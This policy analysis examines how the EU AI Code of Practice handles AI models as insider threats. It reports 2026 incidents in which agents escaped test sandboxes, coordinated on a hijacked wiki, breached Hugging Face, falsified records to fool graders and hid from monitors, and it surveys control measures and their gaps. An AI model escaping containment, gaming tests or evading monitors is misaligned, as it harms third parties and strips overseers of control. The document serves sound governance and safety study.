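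The recital's only stated consequence is that companies should consider trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify systemic risks. It supports including self-exfiltration among those risks before it has harmed anyone, but does not settle how much a company must spend on preventing it.

One of the third draft's drafting principles was that measures should be more stringent for "uncertain risks of severe harm". Under the final text's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art unless a company can conclusively rule out the systemic risk by simpler means. The company therefore bears much of the burden of showing that a danger is absent. However, the recital on proportionality requires both assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risk. Under the third draft's drafting principles, a proportionate measure had to be suitable for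 its purpose, necessary, and not excessively burdensome.

The best argument for acting early is that safeguards and changes to the Code both take time. The chairs noted in the third draft that some mitigations, especially for security, "may take up to a year to implement". They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, and warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. A regulator that waited for a clear case of harm could spend months recognising it and changing the rules, and companies could need another year to comply. If the case involved a model whose weights had escaped, the new safeguards would come too late to contain that model.

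Proof that a model is a threat may also be slow to appear. A company learns about a model's tendencies largely from tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still get good results. A critic can object that this argument makes the theory impossible to refute. The argument justifies better tests and some caution about good results, but good results from varied and realistic tests should still lower the estimate of the risk.

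It is therefore fair to call the reasons the drafters gave in March 2025 speculative, but that does not invalidate the duty. The second draft also listed recognition in major international reports and the existence of workable assessment methods among its considerations for selecting risks, so the selection did not rest on imagination alone. The strength of the case now depends on how models have behaved since then in tests and in use. The argument for precaution is strongest for safeguards that are cheap and useful for other reasons. A sandbox also contains accidental errors, and a check on training data can catch a human saboteur or a corrupted file. The recital gives a company much less reason to adopt an expensive measure whose only purpose is to stop a model from acting against its developer.

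### Safety or security

Some would accept all four premises and still say that the Code is wrong to place the duty under security. Security traditionally keeps unauthorised people away from valuable things. A model that sabotages its developer's research has a fault in its training, so the remedy should be better training. Commitment 5 already mentions defences against a model that subverts its safeguards. Treating the matter as security could also leave it with an IT department that knows little about how models behave.

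The Code treats a model as a possible insider threat partly because security covers more than theft. The third draft's glossary defined cyberattacks as unauthorised actions that compromise "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of what a computer system holds. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, and poisoning training data damages integrity. The draft's security commitment also protected "associated assets", including training data and training code, which may explain why the drafters thought the commitment should cover sabotage.

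Security thinking is also useful because it doesn't assume that training has given a model good tendencies. A security team asks what would happen if training had failed and nobody had noticed, and it looks for safeguards that would work even if the model behaved badly.

The flaw raised in the objection is still real. The rules on insiders are part of Commitment 6, so its exemption covers them too. A company training a model less capable than the best open one has no duty under Appendix 4.4 to check that model's training data for tampering. The exemption makes less sense for sabotage than for theft. There is little point in guarding a model from theft when anyone can download a better one, but poisoned data is harmful either way. The flaw has limited consequences for companies at the frontier, because their newest models are not exempt and need protection against sabotage by any other model,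 including an old or weak one. Commitment 5 may also cover some of the remaining cases. Still, the duty on sabotage would have been more coherent without an exemption designed for stolen weights.

### The burden on research

Restricting models slows work, because an agent in a sandbox cannot freely use the tools that make it productive, and the researchers who depend on it must wait for each extra approval. It may also hinder safety research, since studying how a model works internally often requires direct access to its weights. The same conflict appears in Appendix 3.4 of the Code, which calls for companies to give evaluation teams deep access to their models where appropriate, including to versions with the fewest safety mitigations, but also to consider the security risks of doing so. The background checks in Appendix 4.4 can apply to outside evaluators too.

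The drafters responded to complaints about burden mainly by adding flexibility. The third draft let companies prioritize models that posed greater risks, such as later checkpoints over earlier ones. The final Code lets companies phase in security mitigations as a model becomes more capable and replace the listed measures with equivalent ones. One recital adds that methods that achieve equal or better results more efficiently deserve wider adoption.

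This flexibility answers the objection only if companies use it to get the same protection for less money. It also leaves a difficulty for small developers. The Code lets them shorten their Model Reports, but they need a sandbox as strong as a large company's for an equally capable model.

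## Evidence from tests and incidents

Current models have shown much of the skill needed for self-exfiltration. In 2026, some left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. No one has reported a model taking its own weights in any of the incidents that companies disclosed. The evidence for sabotage is stronger, because agents have worked out ways to falsify records of their own work to try to cheat a test.

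Capability and tendency need separate evidence. In an internal safety test, Anthropic researchers told the model Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. It got out, reached the internet and messaged a researcher, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The test showed that the model could escape, but it is weak evidence that the model would try without being told to. Real incidents can provide evidence of both, although they are not designed to do so.

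### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyber-attacks, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

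Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. A provider that tests one copy of a model at a time may therefore underestimate what many copies can do together.

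OpenAI's agents did limited harm. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents later gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers, but OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

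Published accounts give different dates for the attack, mostly because they measure different things. Agents in training first left each other messages on 12 May and had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. OpenAI cleaned up the affected system in early July after an outage and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the start at 9 July. It reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, a duration that fits the intrusion alone. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives four and a half days for a similar number of actions, which fits a campaign starting on 9 July.

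OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had got in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI then discovered that it was the culprit, as Forlini (2026) recounted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert on 19 July about activity in OpenAI's own systems led investigators to make the connection on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, a day after describing a separate case in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

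OpenAI had signs of the problem almost eight weeks before it understood what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the tests and decided there was no need to stop them.

The agents were also trying to corrupt a test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But the reasoning they wrote as they worked shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they had got the answer, and they spent much of their effort trying to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

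In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had falsified records, all in small and obvious trials. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both findings can be true only if those graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. These attempts to falsify records are hard to exclude from the wide reading of sabotage, because OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. However, the agents' reasoning was almost entirely about deceiving the grader and rarely about deceiving people.

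OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later ran similar tasks with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The July figures therefore overstate how often customers would encounter this behaviour. They are more relevant to insider threats, because a company's own researchers are the people most likely to run a model with its safeguards off.

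The independent inquiry's most reliable findings are its counts of agents and messages, because the investigators could check the message log against the transcripts. Their account of motives is less certain. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, the investigators spent six days on its premises, and they could not run the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

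### The German wiki

OpenAI agents also used DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that agents shared answers to a timed test there, and Fortune (2026) reported that they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak. The software developer Simon Willison dates the last edits to 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a "six-week period", which starts at the first successful edit. Other reports count from the first attempt and round a little over seven weeks up to two months. Most of the activity came in the week from 16 June, when agents made about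 13,000 edits.

The totals also differ. Nightingale, the research group that discovered the activity, found about 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The posts appeared under 3,700 names, but agents chose their own names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

A volunteer moderator spotted what looked like spam on the German wiki on 2 June and started deleting it, although TNW's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that nobody noticed until late August, when the activity was discovered publicly. Agents responded to the deletions by making backup copies with names that would come last in an alphabetical clean-up. Their activity stopped suddenly on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down, but the run may simply have ended.

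Nightingale published its findings on 4 September, about two months after the last edit, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The company called the behaviour misalignment and has since filed a report with the European Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The same article cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they said anything. It is still unclear exactly when the company found out.

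Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm beyond the moderator's extra work. The incident is only modest evidence of the agents' capability, since editing an open wiki takes little skill once an agent can reach it. It is more troubling as evidence of their tendencies, because they used an outside channel thousands of times and adapted when someone tried to clean it up. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had traced similar activity to a dozen more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

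### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had instructions to attack a fictional target in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access.

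| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's credentials | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
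| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, the day after its review began, and disclosed them on 30 July. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything. On 9 September Anthropic described a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and it went undetected for about seven months. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

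Six runs in 141,006 is a very low rate, about one in 23,500. It does not measure the models' tendency to attack real systems, because in most of those runs the model probably had no open route to one. The rate is also accurate only if the search found every case, and the first search missed at least one.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

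There is much less public evidence about Meta. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, an entry in an OECD incident database, names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models escaped controlled environments. Its summary, written by an AI system, merges the three companies' incidents and gives no model, date or target for Meta. The entry is worth following up, but it does not establish what happened.

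METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May 2026 is a better source on the wider industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models to it. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes, fabricating results and trying to hide what they had done. The problem was therefore not confined to one company before the summer, but measuring how common such incidents are would also require a count of total use.

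### Whether any model has taken its own weights

No one has reported a model taking its own weights in any of these cases. Anthropic said that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the three incidents the company disclosed in July. OpenAI's account of what its agents took from Hugging Face and elsewhere lists credentials, code and datasets but no model weights, which is weaker evidence than an explicit denial.

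The Hugging Face case shows several of the abilities that self-exfiltration would require. Agents left a closed environment, gained administrator access inside their developer's network, and moved private files out of protected accounts. The largest file OpenAI describes was 731 megabytes, far smaller than a frontier model's weights. The incident also did not test whether the agents could find those weights and get through whatever protected them.

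There is even less evidence of a tendency to self-exfiltrate. The agents took what seemed useful for passing their test, and their own weights would not have helped. This suggests they were not looking for weights, but it is little reassurance about tasks where having the weights would be useful. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

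The Code's definition of exfiltration also covers access to "associated assets" in secure storage. OpenAI's agents obtained signing keys and other secrets from its internal systems. These secrets are more naturally seen as means of reaching protected assets, though someone could argue that they count as associated assets themselves.

### What tests show about tendency

In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI allowed some of its agents far more reasoning than its public products offer, to measure the most they could do. The longer it let its agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. A short test could therefore miss behaviour that appears only after a model has been stuck on a hard task for a long time.

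A model's tendencies can also change during training. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, had risen sharply. A reassuring test result early in training may therefore be weak evidence of how the finished model will behave. The review covered only one run. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its monitors for this behaviour, so a company without that hindsight might have missed the trend.

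Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Once an agent had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the message board rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Testing an agent alone therefore gives a company only part of the information it needs, even if the agent behaves well. But the attack was not a controlled experiment, and the agents may have been responding to a promising new way to cheat as much as to each other.

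An earlier dispute about Claude Opus 4.6 shows why reassuring assessments need checking. Anthropic rated the model's overall sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic had seen the model send unauthorised emails in rare cases and aggressively acquire authentication tokens, which work like passwords. METR (2026) reviewed the assessment and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed and suspected there was more. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of the same model until August. The break-in was not necessarily sabotage, but it supports METR's doubt.

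### Four explanations

Cheating to complete a task explains most of what happened at Hugging Face. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about the grader, but either motive amounts to cheating. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest time found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, though the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

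Training probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside the limits of their tasks, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. But agents can also cheat when it makes no sense to. These agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that did not exist.

A model might do legitimate work badly, without saying so, because it mistakenly thinks the work is wrong. That would be a different kind of problem from the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the models did too much.

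Ethical doubts had little effect on the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to join, but most continued. One justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Objections occasionally changed what other agents did. When one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

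Poor infrastructure contributed to nearly all the incidents. OpenAI gave its agents a shared internal service that they could misuse, left its best monitors off during the tests and did not act on early warnings. Anthropic's models had internet access that nobody knew about. In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model.

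That explanation became less convincing as more evidence came out. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that Anthropic's own September assessment contradicts it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Anthropic was by then most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness. Weak security gave the models the opportunity, but it does not explain why one model stopped when it realised that its target was real and another carried on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers also expect better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

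The most alarming possibility is that a model has aims of its own that conflict with its developer's. Some of the behaviour at Hugging Face looks like this. Agents gathered credentials and access that were useful to the group but not to their own task, and some gave up their chance of passing to help others. An outside observer could reasonably have called the group power-seeking, which the Code lists as a source of loss-of-control risk.

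The details point to something less stable. The group's projects were mostly about passing the test, and agents readily took on goals from messages that others had posted. Some ran experiments that they expected to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, although other copies of the model would continue. Anthropic saw no evidence in its July cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that each of the four Anthropic incidents involved a single copy of a model that did not try to conceal its actions. Hidden aims remain possible, but the public evidence can be explained without them.

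Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, still called that incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. That description is fair even if the agents were only trying to cheat, because they caused a serious breach while pursuing an ordinary goal, with no instruction to attack anyone. More capable agents could do more damage for equally trivial reasons.

### Which explanations matter to a regulator

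The model's motive matters little when deciding whether a provider should have guarded against an event. The Hugging Face agents tried several ways to reach a result they had reason to know was forbidden. That is enough to make the operation "hostile" in the sense that best fits the Code.

The cause matters more for deciding what the provider should fix. If the main problem was an open connection, the provider can close it and test the repair. If training rewards cheating, closing one connection leaves the tendency in place, and the next model may find another way out. A regulator should want to know whether the behaviour continues after the provider changes the conditions it considers responsible. Evidence of an aim that persisted across many tasks and settings would be much more serious, because the provider could not reduce the risk simply by avoiding impossible tasks or repairing a faulty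 test.

Ethical doubt is the explanation most likely to mislead a regulator, because it could make covertly poor work sound benign. Whatever its reason, a model that quietly weakens safety research can leave a dangerous fault undiscovered. Such damage may also be harder to detect than a break-in. Hugging Face noticed its attacker and told the public before OpenAI understood what had happened, but a company whose model covertly does poor research has no outside victim to alert it.

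## What AI control measures are

A control measure is a safeguard meant to limit the harm a model can do even if its developer cannot trust its aims. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment, asked how "we mitigate harm anyway" if alignment fails. His team borrows heavily from the methods companies use against disloyal employees, but it has to adapt them because an AI agent may act much faster and on a much larger scale.

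The definition depends on a safeguard's purpose, so control measures can fall under either of the Code's two classes, safety and security mitigations. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would probably be a safety mitigation, while the Code lists sandboxes under security. Both are control measures if they would still work on a model trying to get around them. No safeguard works against every possible model, so a company's claim to have a model under control can only apply up to some level of ability.

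### How control differs from other safeguards

Alignment training tries to change what a model tends to do. Control measures assume this training may have failed, and limit what the model can do or how long harmful behaviour can go unnoticed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that a company can make for a model's safety: the model lacks dangerous abilities, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument becomes harder to sustain as models become more capable, so companies have to rely more on control and alignment.

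Safeguards against misuse, such as a filter that blocks questions about making a weapon, are meant to stop users with bad intentions. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires deployment safeguards only before the company releases a model to outsiders. For misalignment, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployments", because a misaligned model could do serious damage even if no one outside the company uses it.

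Security against outsiders keeps out people without access, so it does little about an agent that already has an account. However, AI control uses many of the same measures. Google DeepMind points out that its defences against theft also help to stop a model from exfiltrating itself. It grades these defences on RAND's scale of security levels, but acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for self-exfiltration.

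### Four safeguards that test the definition

A sandbox is a control measure if its purpose is to confine a model whatever the model tries. Some sandboxes have a more limited purpose, for example to stop a faulty program from crashing the computer, and a company cannot assume that these would hold a capable agent. The research sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 was a control measure.

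Refusal training is not a control measure. It teaches a model to turn down certain requests, so it works through the model's own tendencies, and control measures do not rely on those.

A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, is harder to classify as a control measure. Instructions only help if the model is inclined to follow them, so a system prompt alone is not control. The software around the model may be, if it can block an action. In OpenAI's later tests, its usual product instructions and surrounding software could sharply reduce attacks on infrastructure for very little money, but the tests don't show how much each contributed.

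An access log records who opened which file and when. Because a log cannot prevent anything by itself, it is part of a control measure only when the model cannot alter it and somebody reads it in time to act.

### The main families of control measures

| Family | Harm it mainly addresses | Works only if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and limited permissions | Self-exfiltration | The model cannot find a flaw in the barriers | Slower work and less useful agents |
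| Monitoring of actions and visible reasoning | Both | Harmful behaviour leaves signs that the monitor recognises | Computing power and false alarms |
| Independent review of consequential actions | Sabotage | The reviewer can spot the damage and does not share the model's faults | Delay and expert time |
| Limits on internal use | Both | The company knows where its models are running | Lost productivity |
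| Protected records | Sabotage, and the investigation of either harm | The model cannot change the records and somebody checks them | Storage, staff and a new store of sensitive data to protect |
| Pause, shutdown and incident response | Both, once they have begun | People notice in time and have the authority to act | Interrupted research |

#### Isolation and limited permissions

Isolation keeps a model away from things it does not need, such as the internet or the place where its weights are stored. Since July, OpenAI has been rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single program, service or computer. It now requires untrusted code written by models to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separate from the real one. Two independent layers of network restrictions apply to these machines, and further controls should prevent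 a compromised service from loosening its own restrictions.

Permissions may also need to change while an agent is working. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI had judged the risk once, at the start of the test. An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, and he thinks each gain should prompt a new decision about which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

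Strict isolation can be very burdensome. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto fully isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Isolation can prevent an agent from taking model weights by keeping them out of its reach, but it is much less useful against sabotage of work that the company has assigned. For example, an agent assigned to write a safety test needs permission to write it, and can use that permission to write a bad test.

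#### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour that permissions do not prevent. It can cover a model's actions, such as the commands it runs, and its visible reasoning, which is the text many models write while working through a problem. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, as it often did in the July attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Detectors that use little computing power inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power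 used to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely with the type of work.

OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but a monitoring system is likely to do better on an attack its developer has already studied than on an unfamiliar one.

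Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on how the company trains the model. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write what graders favour. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter account by thezvi of the company's August 2026 assessment, reports that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to a good deal of this pressure.

#### Independent review

A person or another model can check an important action before it takes effect. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. Companies can review proposed changes to their own software in the same way, and Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk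 Report* (2025) listed monitoring of these changes among its safeguards.

Review is one of the few measures aimed directly at sabotage, but it may be least reliable against the most skilful saboteurs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three loss-of-control tiers, and the middle one includes a model that can plant software flaws that "survive expert review".

#### Limits on internal use

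A company can bar a new model from certain jobs, such as writing safety tests for its successor, until the company has assessed the risk. Under Google DeepMind's framework, high-risk internal deployments of a model that has reached certain levels of ability need approval from the company's governance body.

Such rules fail if staff can bypass them by accident. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August assessment covered a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since said that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, and asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to good practices.

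#### Protected records

Investigators need reliable records to work out what a model did, and a saboteur has a reason to change them. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It plans to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including models. A model could sabotage that search, so the company will need a way to check the results that does not depend on the same model.

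Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal that a person or a model had substituted a different version. As part of this work, the company began attaching digital signatures to the text its models exchange with its internal systems. It has so far found one rare, harmless fault this way.

#### Pause, shutdown and incident response

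When other measures fail, people have to be able to stop the model. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are supposed to pause the activity. The process could therefore take an hour, during which an agent working at the average pace of those that attacked Hugging Face could take nearly 300 actions.

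OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Faster shutdown means more interruptions from false alarms. It also does not stop staff from dismissing a genuine alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The company's new response plan is supposed to specify who may pause a run, who must be told and who can approve a restart.

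### OpenAI's plan after July 2026

OpenAI's corrective plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. All except alignment consist mainly of control measures. The alignment part includes training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. This training addresses two of the patterns behind the July attack, but OpenAI would still need the other three parts if the training failed.

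The plan disrupted OpenAI's research. For two weeks, the company paused one stage of training on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and a significant amount of work on its upcoming Astra model was waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to those systems first.

Some of the plan was already in force when OpenAI published it, including a requirement to monitor reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Much of the rest was still in progress, such as the shutdown tools and the rules on which behaviour staff must report upwards. The monitoring requirement also leaves out less capable models, although the Code's definition of an insider threat includes them if they have access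 to something sensitive.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

#### OpenAI

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. According to its brief entry on insider threats, OpenAI screens and trains staff, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which block most outgoing connections. A safeguard of this general type failed in July, which shows how little an outsider can learn from such a summary about whether a safeguard is strong enough.

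OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what models can do at each stage, but not which control measures the company must then have. OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, even if the company has no plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that it did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

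#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets one lower and two higher thresholds for models that might act against the company. A model reaches the lower threshold when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable without them. For models that reach the higher thresholds, by greatly speeding up or fully automating AI research, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe.

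This framework does not always require control measures. At the lower threshold, Google DeepMind may accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. It can then rely on an argument that the model is aligned instead of the safeguards that would be needed if that argument were wrong. The deployment safeguards also do not apply to "further development", so they would cover a test like OpenAI's in July only if Google DeepMind treated it as a high-risk internal deployment.

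#### Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July addresses sabotage most directly. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably combine limits on what models can access, review of their code, monitoring, and evidence about their abilities and tendencies.

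This is a recommendation for the industry, however. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee that it will, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

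Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### The assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, all from the research organisation SaferAI, published a comparison of what companies had promised. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

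Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. The median was 21% in the risk reduction category, which includes control measures.

The researchers found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". They wanted specific safeguards, but companies typically described open research directions. If a company only promises to study monitoring, a regulator can't tell which models the company will monitor or what will happen when an alarm goes off.

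The scores are based on documents, so they may leave out strong safeguards that a company had but did not write down, and include others that it did not use. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark came from earlier work by a group that included one of them, Siméon Campos, and another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. These limits make small differences between companies unimportant, but they don't much weaken the finding about loss of control, because it concerns something largely missing across the industry.

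The frameworks have since become stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version sets such criteria. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considered the new version better overall but found that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, adding regular public reports, for which it seeks outside review, but dropping the commitment to pause.

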